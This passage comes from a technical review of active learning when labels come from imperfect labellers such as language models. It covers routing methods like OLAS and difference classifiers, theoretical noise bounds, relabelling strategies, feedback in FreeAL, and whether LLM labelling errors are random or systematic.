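The fake-news results support raising the confidence threshold to filter out the model's mistakes, but the right threshold differed between tasks, and finding it takes gold labels. A high threshold also does not remove mistakes that the model makes with 99% confidence.

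Another reply is to find doubtful labels without relying on the model's own stated confidence. DALL uses conflicts between rules, and Google's ad reviewers look at pairs of similar ads with opposite labels. Xia and colleagues describe a system in which a language model writes an explanation for each label, a separate verifier scores the label's quality, and people relabel some of the low-scoring cases. The explanations may not help the verifier much, though, since Hasan and colleagues found that models often gave fluent reasons for wrong labels.

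A third option is to have people check a random sample of the confident labels. At 8 cents each, 200 checks cost only $16. They won't correct many mistakes directly, but they can reveal a kind of example that the model mislabels, and the project can then send all examples of that kind to a person.

### Matching examples to labellers

*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues, 2025) uses the student's uncertainty to decide which labeller gets each example. The chance of a wrong label is a function ε(a, e), where a is the labeller's general accuracy and e is the student's entropy on the example, capped at 1. This chance falls as a rises and grows with e, on the assumption that examples the student is uncertain about will often be hard for the labeller too. Each labeller can label only a limited number of examples per round.

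The aim is to make the worst label in the batch as reliable as possible. Ahadi and colleagues prove that the best policy is to give the examples with the highest entropy to the most accurate labeller until that labeller has no time left, then give the next examples to the next most accurate labeller, and so on. The result holds for any function ε with the two properties above.

Suppose the chance of error follows ε = e(1 − a), one of the functions they tested, and four examples have entropies of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. An expert with 95% accuracy has time to label two of them, and a language model with 80% accuracy labels the rest. If the expert takes the two hardest, the chances of error are 0.05 and 0.04 for the expert's labels and 0.10 and 0.04 for the model's. If the expert takes the two easiest, the model's chance of error on the hardest example is 0.20.

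The method, OLAS, can also reject labels that are too risky. With a limit of 0.08, the model would not label the example with an entropy of 0.5, which would stay in the pool for a later round. To estimate ε, OLAS has every labeller label a gold set, then fits a logistic regression to predict errors from entropy and accuracy.

OLAS had the highest or nearly the highest accuracy in most of the tests, which included a set of Ford warranty claims. It was designed for labellers such as Ford's technicians, who differ in skill and have limited time. A language model can be included as a labeller with almost unlimited capacity, but its errors may not follow the pattern OLAS assumes. FutureSearch's labeller, for example, was rarely wrong on texts that had confused the student. A language model can also be wrong where the student is confident, especially if the student has already learned the mistake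 from earlier labels. OLAS would then give the example low priority for the expert, or not select it at all.

### Learning where the weak labeller goes wrong

Zhang and Chaudhuri's *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (2015) addresses confident mistakes more directly. It assumes a strong labeller, such as a physician, whose labels define the right answer, and a cheaper weak one, such as a medical resident. A second classifier, called the difference classifier, learns to predict where the two will disagree. It can do this however confident the weak labeller is, as long as the weak labeller's mistakes follow a pattern.

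The algorithm works in rounds:

1. It keeps track of all the versions of the student that are still plausible given the labels so far. If they all agree on an example, it adopts their answer and asks nobody.
2. From the examples on which they disagree, it draws a random sample and gets labels from both the weak and the strong labeller.
3. It trains the difference classifier on this sample.
4. For further disputed examples, it asks the strong labeller if the difference classifier predicts a disagreement, and the weak labeller if not.
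5. It uses the new labels to rule out more versions of the student and repeats the process with a stricter error target.

An ordinary difference classifier would be unsafe because whenever it wrongly predicts that the labellers agree, a bad label enters the training set, and more data of the same kind will not remove the bias. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore strictly limit these errors and, within that limit, have the classifier send as few examples as possible to the strong labeller. Training the classifier only on disputed examples reduces the number of strong labels it needs.

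Their guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

err(ĥ) ≤ err(h*) + ε

where ĥ is the finished student, h* is the best possible student of its type, and err is the rate of disagreement with the strong labeller. Here ε is the extra error that the user is willing to accept. The guarantee requires a difference classifier with few misses to exist, which is easy to satisfy, because a classifier that always predicts disagreement never misses. But it also sends every disputed example to the strong labeller and saves nothing. To save labels, the classifier must be able to predict agreement on a good share of the disputed examples and be right.

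Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of strong labels is at most about

s × d × (ν²/ε² + 1) + θ × d′ × (ν/ε + 1)

where ν is the best student's error, and d and d′ measure the complexity of the student and the difference classifier. The quantity θ describes how slowly the disputed region shrinks, and s is smaller when the difference classifier can leave more of that region to the weak labeller. The first term is the cost of training the student, and without a weak labeller it would have θ in place of s. The second is the cost of training the difference classifier. If ν is above zero, the first term grows much faster as ε shrinks, so the difference classifier becomes a minor expense. In the worst case, s is about as large as θ and there is no saving.

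Savings also disappear in later rounds if the weak labeller is wrong mainly on borderline examples, since those are the ones still in dispute. The method does poorly when the weak labeller's errors are random, because there is no pattern to learn. Even when there is a pattern, the method assumes that a difference classifier can capture it, and Chen, Sankararaman and colleagues (2022) consider this a strong assumption. They propose an alternative algorithm, Weak Labeler Active Cover, for examples that arrive one at a time.

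Language models' errors often follow a pattern, such as GPT-5.2's tendency to mark comments about border control as hostile. A difference classifier could learn to send those comments to a person, however confident GPT-5.2 was, but it would have to be trained on enough of them. Only 51 of the 5,000 comments that people labelled were about border control, so a random sample of 400 would contain about four.

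The formulas are also no guide to how many labels to buy, because they cover the worst case and usually give numbers that are far too high. With ε and δ both at 0.05 and half the pool in dispute, the formula for the difference classifier's training set gives about 15 million examples labelled by both sources, even for the simplest kind of classifier. A project can still use the idea by training a small classifier on the examples that both a person and the model have labelled, but without the guarantee.

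### Splitting the budget

There is no established formula for dividing money between human and model labellers. In their 2025 survey, Xia and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with how to route examples according to what each labeller is good at. Active learning research has usually counted the budget in labels, as if each cost the same. But a language model's price depends on the length of the text and the reply, so a mixed budget and any rule for when to stop labelling have to be set in money.

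The human labelling budget should go first to the gold set, which a project needs whether humans or a model label the training data. Routing also needs gold labels, to choose a confidence threshold, estimate OLAS's error function or train a difference classifier. If the final test reuses these labels, it will favour the routing rule they helped to choose, so the two sets should be separate.

Adding worked examples to the model's prompt is also worth trying before paying people to relabel, because it costs less. Rouzegar and Makrehchi had GPT-3.5 label every text, with one example in the prompt for texts on which it had been confident and three for the others. On film reviews, this raised the student's F1 from 0.963 to 0.977 at a total cost of $4, whereas sending the doubtful reviews to people had achieved 0.978 for $442. On film genres, however, the examples raised F1 only from 0.434 to 0.500,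 far below the 0.827 that the student reached when people labelled everything below 90% confidence.

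## How labelling errors behave over successive rounds

If some of the labels in an active learning loop are wrong, the mistakes might build on each other from round to round. Three different processes can cause trouble:

- Errors can simply accumulate. Every batch contains some wrong labels, so their number grows, but their share of the training set stays the same.
- The selection rule can favour examples that the labeller also tends to get wrong. Selected batches then contain a larger share of wrong labels than random ones would.
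- Earlier labels can influence later ones. This feedback occurs when a program puts the labeller's own answers into its prompt as worked examples or retrains the labeller on them, as when a model judges its own training data.

Accumulation and selection do not change the labeller itself. Only feedback can make it better or worse with each round.

### A worked example

Suppose that 90% of a pool is easy and 10% is hard, and that a language model mislabels 5% of the easy examples and 30% of the hard ones. If the loop chooses examples at random, 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 7.5% of the labels will be wrong on average. After ten batches of 50, about 38 of the 500 labels will be wrong, and the expected error rate is the same in the tenth batch as in the first.

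If a selection rule fills 60% of each batch with hard examples, the share of wrong labels rises to 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 20%, or 100 in 500. But the 500 selected examples also include 210 hard ones with correct labels, compared with 35 among 500 random ones. The student may gain more from the extra correct labels on hard examples than it loses from the extra mistakes, especially if the mistakes follow no pattern.

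The error rate in the labels also has a limit. As long as the model and the prompt stay the same, the expected error of a batch ranges from 5% if every example is easy to 30% if every example is hard. Wrong labels can distort the student and may change the mix of examples it chooses, but the expected error stays within this range. If the loop runs until the pool is empty, the overall share of wrong labels returns to 7.5%, the same as for a project that labels everything.

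In several of the loops in earlier sections, the model's labels did not depend on its earlier ones. Hakimi and colleagues collected all their TikTok labels before the loops began, and LLMaAA's prompts contained human-labelled examples rather than the model's own answers.

Feedback removes the 30% limit. Suppose that each percentage point of wrong labels in one batch adds k points to the error of the next. If e is the error without feedback and xₙ is the error of batch n, then

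xₙ₊₁ = e + k xₙ

Suppose the first batch of labels has an error rate of e, and each later batch has an error rate of e plus k times the previous batch's rate. If k is less than 1 − e, the error rate levels off at e / (1 − k), the solution of x = e + kx. With e at 20% and k at 0.5, the first four batches are 20%, 30%, 35% and 37.5% wrong, and the error rate levels off at 40%. If k is 1 − e or more, which in this example means 0.8 or more, the error rate rises towards 100%.

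| | First batch | Tenth batch | Wrong labels in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, no feedback | 7.5% | 7.5% | 38 |
| Selection, no feedback | 20% | 20% | 100 |
| Selection, k = 0.2 | 20% | 25% | 122 |
| Selection, k = 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 180 |
| Selection, k = 1 | 20% | 100% | 400 |

In a real loop, the error rate may rise because of feedback, where earlier labels affect the labeller's later ones, or because the selection rule is finding more hard examples. One way to tell the difference is to have the labeller relabel the same fixed sample in every round. If its accuracy on that sample falls, earlier labels are affecting the labeller.

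### How noise limits the savings from selection

When every label is correct, choosing which examples to label can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a student model only has to find the spam score above which every email is spam. Getting the error down to 1% takes on the order of 100 labels if the emails are chosen at random. It takes about seven with a binary search, which always picks an email from the middle of the remaining range. Halving the allowed error doubles the number of labels needed with random choice but adds only one to the binary search.

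Noise changes this, because one wrong answer can send the search into the wrong half. Write η for the share of labels that even the best possible student would get wrong, and ε for the extra error that the user will accept. Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, proved that for any η greater than ε there is some data on which every selection method needs on the order of

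η² / ε²

labels to have a better than even chance of success. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) raises this lower bound to the order of dη²/ε², where d measures the complexity of the student. With η at 20% and ε at 2%, η²/ε² is 100. With ε at 1%, it is 400. Halving the allowed extra error now quadruples the number of labels instead of adding one.

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, use a pool containing a single example to explain the difficulty. Its label is positive with a probability slightly above or slightly below one half, and the student has to work out which. This is like working out which way a coin is biased, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses for a small bias ε. Clever selection can't help because there is only one example to ask about.

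On the same worst-case data, random choice needs on the order of dη/ε² labels, so selection multiplies the number needed by η. Ignoring constants, random choice needs about 13 times as many labels as selection when η is 7.5% and five times as many when it is 20%. Noise therefore increases the number of labels a project needs and reduces the advantage of selecting them. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) showed that selection can always shrink the main term of the formula in proportion to η, whatever the type of student. Earlier general analyses guaranteed a saving only in restricted cases.

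The kind of error matters as well as the amount. Kääriäinen also found that if each label has the same independent chance of being wrong, below one half, and the student can represent the right answer, learning is almost as easy as with perfect labels, because a program can ask about the same example many times and take the majority answer. But if the labels follow a consistent rule that the student cannot represent, the 1/ε² limit applies again, even without any randomness in the labels.

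A language model that gives the same answer every time is probably closer to this second situation. Its mistakes are part of a consistent rule, which may be too complicated for a small student to copy. The formulas also measure error against the labels supplied, not the true labels. A student could reproduce a biased labeller perfectly, with η at zero, and still be wrong wherever the labeller is.

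Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy avoid the lower bound by letting the trained student abstain. If the penalty for abstaining is slightly below the 50% error of a random guess, the number of labels can again grow very slowly as ε shrinks, because the student no longer has to decide every uncertain case. But their bound contains a factor of 1/p², where p is the difference between 50% and the penalty. At a penalty of 49%, this factor is 10,000, so the formula doesn't help in setting a labelling budget. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) describes an algorithm that abstains only where the true label is close to random. This avoids "noise-seeking", where active learning tends to use its labelling budget on examples whose labels are largely chance. In practice, a project could send such examples to an expert.

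These results describe worst cases, and choosing which examples to label often helps even when the data is imperfect. On five standard datasets, the selection method in *Importance Weighted Active Learning* used 40% to 82% of the labels, and its error was about the same as ordinary training's or lower. It saved the fewest labels on the dataset where ordinary training made the most errors (28.6%), as the theory would suggest, though five datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

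### Errors on the texts that a selection rule picks

The worked example assumes that a selection rule picks examples that are hard for both the labeller and the student. Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025), in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, argue that both people and AI models find some examples inherently harder to label, and that these examples tend to be similar. A rule that looks for difficult areas of the pool could therefore pick many hard examples at once.

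*An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (Totakura, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides data on how large this effect is for people. Nine or ten crowd workers labelled 3,000 news articles, 3,000 consumer complaints and 3,000 film plots, and could decline to label a text if they were unsure. On average they chose the right label for 74% of the news articles, 79% of the complaints and 56% of the plots.

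The researchers then ran active learning loops in which BERT began with 500 correctly labelled texts and selected more over ten rounds. For the simpler selection rules, the program looked up the answer that a randomly chosen worker had given. These are the shares of selected texts for which the worker gave a wrong label or none:

| Selection rule | News | Complaints | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
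| Random choice | 29% | 28% | 43% |
| Maximum entropy | 34% | 33% | 50% |
| BADGE | 29% | 27% | 43% |
| Core-Set | 25% | 30% | 46% |

Selecting by entropy raised the failure rate by about 5 to 7 percentage points. The batches contained only about 20 texts and varied a good deal, so the gap on any one dataset could be due to chance, but the rate rose on all three. The increase is much smaller than the jump from 7.5% to 20% in the worked example. BADGE, which combines uncertainty with variety, had almost the same failure rate as random choice, so the effect seems to depend on how strongly a selection rule favours uncertain texts.

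The overlap may be even smaller when a language model does the labelling. FutureSearch's labeller, for example, was rarely wrong on the entries its loop selected. A task on which the language model often makes mistakes would be a better test.

Totakura and colleagues also replaced the crowd workers with ten simple classifiers trained on the same 500 news articles as the student. For most selection methods, the student's accuracy then stayed flat or fell over successive rounds, probably because the classifiers' labels added little information to what the student had already learned from those articles. The result doesn't carry over directly to language models, which are also trained on data from outside the project, but it is a reason to avoid labellers that have no more information than the student.

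### Wrong labels near the boundary

Selection can also make each wrong label more harmful without making wrong labels more common. Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, tested this on four image datasets of handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and tissue samples. In their main experiments, they gave 30% of the images a random wrong label. The errors did not depend on image content, so selected and random batches had the same expected share of wrong labels.

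Selection by uncertainty beat random choice when the labels were correct, as it usually does, but did worse than random choice when they were noisy. Forhad and Shi attribute this to uncertain examples being near the boundary between two classes, where each label strongly influences the student. The noise may also have made the selection worse. The starting set was as noisy as the rest, so the first student's uncertainty was probably a poor guide to which images were worth labelling.

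Even so, the students continued to learn. In another experiment, Forhad and Shi replaced the random errors with regular confusions between digits, such as labelling a 7 as a 1. With no attempt to correct the labels, accuracy rose from 16.8% to 70.1% after 50 rounds. The numbers of wrong and correct labels both grew throughout.

### Relabelling an old example or labelling a new one

A project can spend part of its budget on checking the labels it already has, but whether this helps depends on which labels it checks. Suppose a labeller is wrong at random on 30% of examples, and a program replaces old labels with new ones from the same labeller, each of which also has a 30% chance of being wrong. In a random group of 100 labels, the program would on average correct 21 of the 30 wrong labels and replace 21 of the 70 correct labels with wrong ones, leaving the number of errors unchanged. Relabelling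 reduces the number of errors only if more than 30% of the chosen labels were wrong.

Forhad and Shi therefore look for suspicious labels. Their method uses 20% of the budget for relabelling and scores each labelled image by how close it is to the boundary between classes and by how much its label conflicts with those of similar images. It gives more weight to the boundary in early rounds and to the conflicts in later ones. By the later rounds, accuracy was 95% on digits, 74% on clothing and 47% on everyday objects, compared with 88%, 69% and 43% with random relabelling.

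Targeting also helped when the errors were regular confusions between digits:

| Use of the budget | Accuracy after 25 rounds | Accuracy after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| New labels only | 47.9% | 70.1% |
| Some random relabelling | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| ActiveLab, an earlier relabelling method | 72.8% | 83.7% |
| Forhad and Shi's method | 68.2% | 84.9% |

Random relabelling shouldn't change the share of wrong labels on average, so its gain is surprising and may be partly luck. Targeted relabelling worked, but no way of targeting was clearly best, since ActiveLab was also ahead for part of the experiment. When only 10% of the labels were wrong, the relabelling methods differed very little.

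Forhad and Shi's mathematical argument for relabelling is much too optimistic. They use a Poisson formula to calculate the chance that a label is still wrong after repeated checks, which gives 0.3% for a 30% error rate and three checks. But at that error rate, three independent labels would all be wrong 2.7% of the time. On a yes-or-no task, a majority vote of three would be wrong 21.6% of the time, and a vote of five 16.3%.

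Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Re-Active Learning*, studied when another label for an old example is worth more than a first label for a new one. They found that ordinary uncertainty-based selection fails badly if the program may choose either. The most uncertain example is the one closest to the decision boundary, and it often already has a label. If the new label agrees with the old one, the training data don't change, so neither does the student, and the program can keep selecting the same example indefinitely. A language model that always repeats its answer would make this loop even harder to escape.

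Their alternative, impact sampling, selects the label that could change the student most:

1. For each candidate, the program retrains the student twice, once as if the new label were positive and once as if it were negative.
2. It counts how many of the student's predictions on other examples change in each case, and takes the larger number.
3. If the candidate already has labels, it allows for the number of further labels needed to overturn them. Overturning two positive labels by majority vote takes three negative ones, so the program divides the impact of a negative label by three.
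4. It requests a label for the candidate with the highest score.

To save time, the program evaluates only a few candidates at each step. Lin and colleagues tested the method on 250 artificial datasets in which a quarter of the labels were wrong at random. With a budget of 1,000 labels and 90 features per example, impact sampling produced significantly more accurate student models than selecting only new examples. With ten features, the task was so easy that all the methods performed about equally well.

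Impact sampling was also tested with labels from real people. It clearly won on 2,000 sentences, where the task was to say whether each sentence stated someone's birthplace. On about 3,900 images of galaxies, its advantage was too small to rule out chance.

The method is slow. On the birthplace sentences, Lin and colleagues needed about 26 seconds to choose each example, roughly as long as a person would take to label it. At that rate, choosing 1,000 examples takes more than seven hours. If a language model can supply 1,000 labels for about a dollar, buying more labels makes more sense than running the calculation.

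*To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* (2014), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, found that even with human labellers, classifiers often do better with one noisy label on each of many examples than with several labels on fewer examples. Relabelling was more useful when the student was complex, the noise was moderate and the budget was small.

Relabelling did help in Totakura and colleagues' experiment with film plots, where workers got nearly half of the labels wrong and labels from more accurate workers used more of the budget. One method, Incremental, had several workers label the same plot. It selected only about four plots per round, three of which ended up with the right label. Another, ImpOr, tried to find the best worker for each plot and collected about 28 labels per round, of which only 13 were right. Incremental produced the best student of the eight methods tested, despite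 labelling far fewer plots, and ImpOr produced the worst.

Repeated labels can't correct a mistake that every labeller makes. All ten workers gave the wrong label to 89 of the 3,000 news articles and 36 of the 3,000 complaints, and all nine who labelled film plots got the same 16 wrong. One of those 89 articles, about currency traders' views on the dollar, had the gold label "World", but nine workers chose "Business" and one chose "Sports". The nine may well have had the better answer, so some of these mistakes may be faults in the gold labels.

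Gupta, Sahu and Lin (2019), in *Noisy Batch Active Learning with Deterministic Annealing*, found the same problem in sound recordings, where 10% of the labels in some classes were wrong even after a majority vote of five workers. Their method still assumes that errors don't depend on an example's content. It adds a final layer to the student that learns how often the labeller confuses each pair of classes, and removes the layer after training. This layer can learn that a labeller often mistakes one class for another, but not that it does so only for certain kinds of example.

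Some selection rules treat each labelled example as covering the area around it and pick the next one elsewhere. If the label is wrong, the student learns the wrong answer for that area and the program doesn't return to correct it. Shafir and colleagues suggest replacing a doubtful example instead of relabelling it. After each batch, a filter flags labels that are probably wrong, and the program treats the area around each one as still uncovered and picks another example there. If a labeller's errors tend to cluster, a second version of the method returns to flagged areas less often, so that it doesn't spend the whole budget on cases that nobody can label reliably.

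### Feedback in FreeAL

None of these relabelling and selection experiments could have detected feedback, because they measured the harm that wrong labels do to a student while assuming that the labeller stays the same. Forhad and Shi set the labeller's error rate themselves, as Lin and colleagues did in their simulations, and the studies with real workers used answers collected in advance.

Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *FreeAL*, did measure feedback. In their system, a language model labels the training data, a student filters the labels, and the model uses the best of them as worked examples when it labels the data again. No human labels enter the process. The language model was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the student was RoBERTa, or a version of it trained on scientific papers for the medical tasks. The process has five steps:

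1. GPT-3.5 reads some unlabelled texts and writes similar ones of its own, each with a label.
2. It labels the whole training set. Each prompt contains the invented examples that are most similar to the text in question, usually ten of them.
3. The student trains on these labels. If an example has a high loss, the program treats its label as probably wrong and ignores it. It still uses the text, by training the student to give the same answer to the text and to a paraphrase.
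4. In each category, the program takes the 20% of examples with the lowest loss and picks a varied, representative set from among them.
5. GPT-3.5 relabels the other 80% with these examples in its prompt, and the student trains again.

Some of the high-loss examples will be rare ones with correct labels, but FreeAL sends them back to GPT-3.5 to be relabelled instead of discarding them.

The table shows how well each stage labelled the training data. The figures are F1 for the three name-finding tasks and accuracy for the other two:

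| Stage | Question types | Disease names | Chemical names | Names in news | Medical abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, instructions only | 43.4 | 27.7 | 69.3 | 64.2 | 59.5 |
| GPT-3.5, invented examples | 70.7 | 47.1 | 81.1 | 70.9 | 59.8 |
| Student, first training | 76.8 | 52.9 | 81.6 | 74.5 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3.5, examples chosen by the student | 77.7 | 52.6 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 61.4 |
| Student, second training | 81.6 | 59.3 | 82.8 | 78.8 | 62.2 |

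Labelling errors became less common over successive rounds. When labelling question types in the TREC dataset, the share of wrong labels fell from 57% to 18%. Labels for disease names improved by nearly 32 points. The only decline was also on disease names, where GPT-3.5's second set of labels was 0.3 points worse than the student model's predictions, though still 5.5 points better than GPT-3.5's first set.

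Much of the improvement came before the student chose any examples, though. The invented examples account for 27 of the 38 points gained on question types and 19 of the 32 on disease names. They probably helped by showing GPT-3.5 what the texts and labels looked like. The examples the student chose then raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on question types by another seven points.

The starting figure for question types also makes the gain look larger than it would be on new data. On the separate test questions, GPT-3.5 scored 77.2% with instructions alone. The student's examples did not improve its accuracy on these questions, which was 80.0% before it received them and 79.8% after. The student improved on the same questions, from 86.8% after its first round of training to 91.4% after its second.

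Results on medical abstracts barely improved at any stage, but there was little room for improvement. A student trained on human labels scored only 64.0% on the test abstracts, compared with 62.6% for FreeAL's student. The labels may be ambiguous, or the task may be too hard for a student of this size. FreeAL fell further short on disease names, where its student reached an F1 of 58.9 on the test texts, compared with 75.4 for the student trained on human labels.

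Xiao and colleagues also tested feedback without the student's filter, on two sets of film reviews. They gave GPT-3.5 its own first set of labels as worked examples, including the wrong ones. Its accuracy on test reviews still rose, from 93.7% to 95.4% on one set and from 90.9% to 92.2% on the other. With the student's filter, it reached 95.9% and 93.1%. The task was easy, and more than nine in ten labels were already right before feedback. A harder task, such as finding disease names, would have been a more severe test.

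In the worked example, a filter would reduce k by keeping wrong labels out of the prompt. If k is 0.5 and the filter stops three quarters of the wrong labels, k falls to 0.125 and the error settles at about 23% instead of 40%.

Feedback also occurs when the student labels examples for itself. *SoCal* (Kiyasseh, Clifton and Zhu, 2020) describes a system for heart recordings in which a second network predicts whether the student's answer is likely to be wrong. If so, the system sends the recording to a doctor. Otherwise, it uses the student's answer as the label. Every selected recording goes to the doctor until the second network can distinguish likely mistakes from correct answers well enough.

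Xiao and colleagues tried the simplest version of self-labelling, in which the student retrained on its own predictions with no further help from GPT-3.5. Its accuracy on two sets of film reviews hardly changed, going from 94.29% to 94.27% on one and from 89.35% to 89.55% on the other. The student had no new information with which to correct its mistakes. When GPT-3.5 relabelled the data between the two training stages, accuracy reached 94.66% and 90.20%.

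The main version of FreeAL uses feedback but labels the whole training set, so the labelled set doesn't grow gradually as it does in active learning. A cheaper version, in which GPT-3.5 labels a random 10% of the texts in each round, comes closer. Over three rounds, the student's accuracy rose from 88.0% to 93.7% and then 93.8% on the first set of film reviews, and from 81.2% to 87.8% and then 89.0% on the second. Xiao and colleagues left uncertainty-based selection for later work.

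The filter is weakest against consistent mistakes. If GPT-3.5 always mislabels a certain kind of text the same way, the student can easily learn the mistake, and the wrong labels will have a low loss. The program may then put these wrong labels into the prompt as examples. The experiment made only two full passes through the data, too few to tell whether such mistakes would spread in a longer loop.

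## Whether language models' errors are random or systematic

A model trained on enough labels can average out the labeller's random errors, but it learns the systematic ones. Much of the dispute over who should label therefore depends on which kind of error a language model mostly makes. If its errors are mostly random, a project can have it label the whole pool so that the errors cancel out, or take a vote among several models. If they are mostly systematic, extra labels repeat the same mistakes, and someone who knows the right answers has to find and correct them.

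### Why a student can be right more often than its labeller

Zhang and colleagues tried to explain why LLMaAA's students beat their labellers, which they did even without reweighting. They consider a task with two possible labels and a labeller that is right on every text with the same probability p, which is above one half. Write S for the probability that the student gives to the right label. The student's average loss over many texts is

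−p log S − (1 − p) log(1 − S)

which is lowest when S equals p. A student trained on labels that are right 60% of the time therefore learns to give the right label a probability of 0.6. Because it then answers with the more probable label, it is right every time.

The argument holds only with unlimited data and a student model that can learn any pattern. Its most doubtful assumption is that p is the same for every text, so that errors don't depend on content. A language model at its most predictable setting always gives the same answer to the same text, so its errors on that text are hardly random. Zhang and colleagues reply that the errors are still random across the whole range of texts, but this is true only if nothing in the texts predicts where the errors fall.

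A student model can be more accurate overall than the language model that labelled its training data, even when some of the labeller's errors are systematic. Suppose a labeller looking for hostile comments is right on 90% of 900 ordinary comments but on only 30% of 100 harmless comments about border policy, for an overall accuracy of 84%. An ideal student would learn the labeller's most common answer for each group, so it would get all 900 ordinary comments right and all 100 border comments wrong. Its overall accuracy would be 90%, but its accuracy on border policy would be zero, compared with the labeller's 30%.

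Zhang and colleagues call their setting "much-relaxed" and leave a rigorous analysis for later. Their gains were far smaller than the argument allows, but they used only 500 labels, while the argument assumes unlimited data.

### The error that more labels can't remove

In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Yucheng Lu and Kazimier Smith are more pessimistic. They compare three sets of probabilities for the label of a text: the true ones (P), the labeller's (P_S) and the student's (P̂). The student's expected error is approximately

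KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. E is an average over the training sets that the labeller could have produced. The first term depends only on the labeller, so adding labels shrinks only the second term.

This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' argument because the two concern different quantities. When every label has a 60% chance of being right, the first term is −ln 0.6 = 0.51, however many labels the student sees. The student still picks the right label every time, but with less confidence than it should have. On the border comments, where only 30% of labels are right, the first term is −ln 0.3 = 1.20, and the student picks the wrong label. The permanent part of the error therefore includes both random and systematic mistakes, and we can't work out from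 the formula alone how many of the student's answers will be wrong.

Lu and Smith therefore also ran an experiment, training RoBERTa on up to 5,000 texts from each of four datasets. The labels were either gold labels or came from the 3-billion- or 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model. The tasks were to judge film reviews as positive or negative, sort products into four categories, decide whether a sentence from a party manifesto is about the past, present or future, and sort tweets into hate speech, other offensive language or neither. They trained each RoBERTa student five times.

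| Measure and training labels | Film reviews | Products | Manifestos | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, gold | 93.8% | 96.3% | 83.6% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy, Qwen 3B | 93.3% | 66.1% | 66.0% | 86.9% |
| Accuracy, Qwen 7B | 93.0% | 92.7% | 71.5% | 83.9% |
| Macro-F1, gold | 93.8 | 96.2 | 79.4 | 75.2 |
| Macro-F1, Qwen 3B | 93.3 | 66.6 | 41.9 | 65.2 |
| Macro-F1, Qwen 7B | 92.9 | 92.9 | 60.6 | 56.5 |
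| Same answer in all five runs, gold | 90% | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Same answer in all five runs, Qwen 3B | 90% | 70% | 50% | 47% |
| Same answer in all five runs, Qwen 7B | 87% | 69% | 30% | 77% |

On film reviews, the choice of labels made almost no difference. On manifestos and tweets, macro-F1 fell much further than accuracy, so performance dropped most on the rare classes. Lu and Smith read through the errors and found that both Qwen and the students trained on its labels did badly on these classes, a systematic error that passed from labeller to student. These students also stopped improving at a smaller training-set size, as one would expect if part of their error came from the labeller.

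The students' instability is harder to interpret. Lu and Smith suggest that small changes in the training data have larger effects where the labeller is far from the truth. But a student should easily learn a perfectly consistent mistake and repeat it in every run. Answers that change from run to run suggest instead that Qwen gave conflicting labels to similar texts, so the student had no consistent pattern to learn. In the TikTok study, by contrast, Hakimi and colleagues' students were often confident in the mistakes they made after training on labels from much stronger models. Small models' errors may be more erratic than those of stronger models.

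Lu and Smith also conclude that a larger labeller doesn't make students more stable. Their results on manifestos support this, but on tweets the share of unchanged answers rose from 47% to 77% with the larger labeller. Seven billion parameters is small for a labeller, and Lu and Smith accept that better models may make their warning less relevant.

### Stronger labellers

When a task has more than two labels, a student model can learn the right one without it being in the majority. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) shows that, for a simplified student, the right label must be more common than every wrong label by some margin among the texts of each class. Suppose there are nine classes and half the labels in each are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, each wrong label gets only about 6% of the texts, compared with 50% for the right one. If the errors all fall in one wrong class,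 the two labels are tied and the condition isn't met.

In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared patterns of labelling error. They trained BERT to classify the relationship between two nouns in a sentence as one of nine kinds, such as cause and effect or part and whole. The 1,749 training sentences had labels with artificial errors, labels from language models, or labels chosen by majority vote among 164 rules written by experts.

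| Training labels | Labels that were right | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial errors, spread evenly | 50% | 65.1% |
| Artificial errors, dependent on the text | 50% | 59.8% |
| Artificial errors, always the next class | 50% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 51% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 58.6% |
| Experts' rules | about 84% | 84.1% |

With the same number of wrong labels, the student's accuracy ranged from 41% to 65% depending on the pattern of errors. The language models' errors were more harmful than evenly spread ones. GPT-4o's labels were 61% correct, yet they produced a worse student than artificial labels that were only 50% correct.

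The language models' accuracy also varied widely between the nine relationships, and the models tended to confuse relationships with related meanings. Llama 3 and GPT-4 made many of the same confusions. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it gave every model the same one-line definition of each relationship. These models date from 2024. The experts' rules made far fewer errors than the models, so the table can't show whether the rules' pattern of errors was any less harmful.

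*Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found similar evidence in labels for YouTube replies, where generative models agreed more with each other than with people. A simulation fitted the labels best when it assumed that the models agreed on the easiest 20% of replies and varied randomly around a shared answer on the rest. Choosing the model and prompt with the highest F1 didn't reduce the bias.

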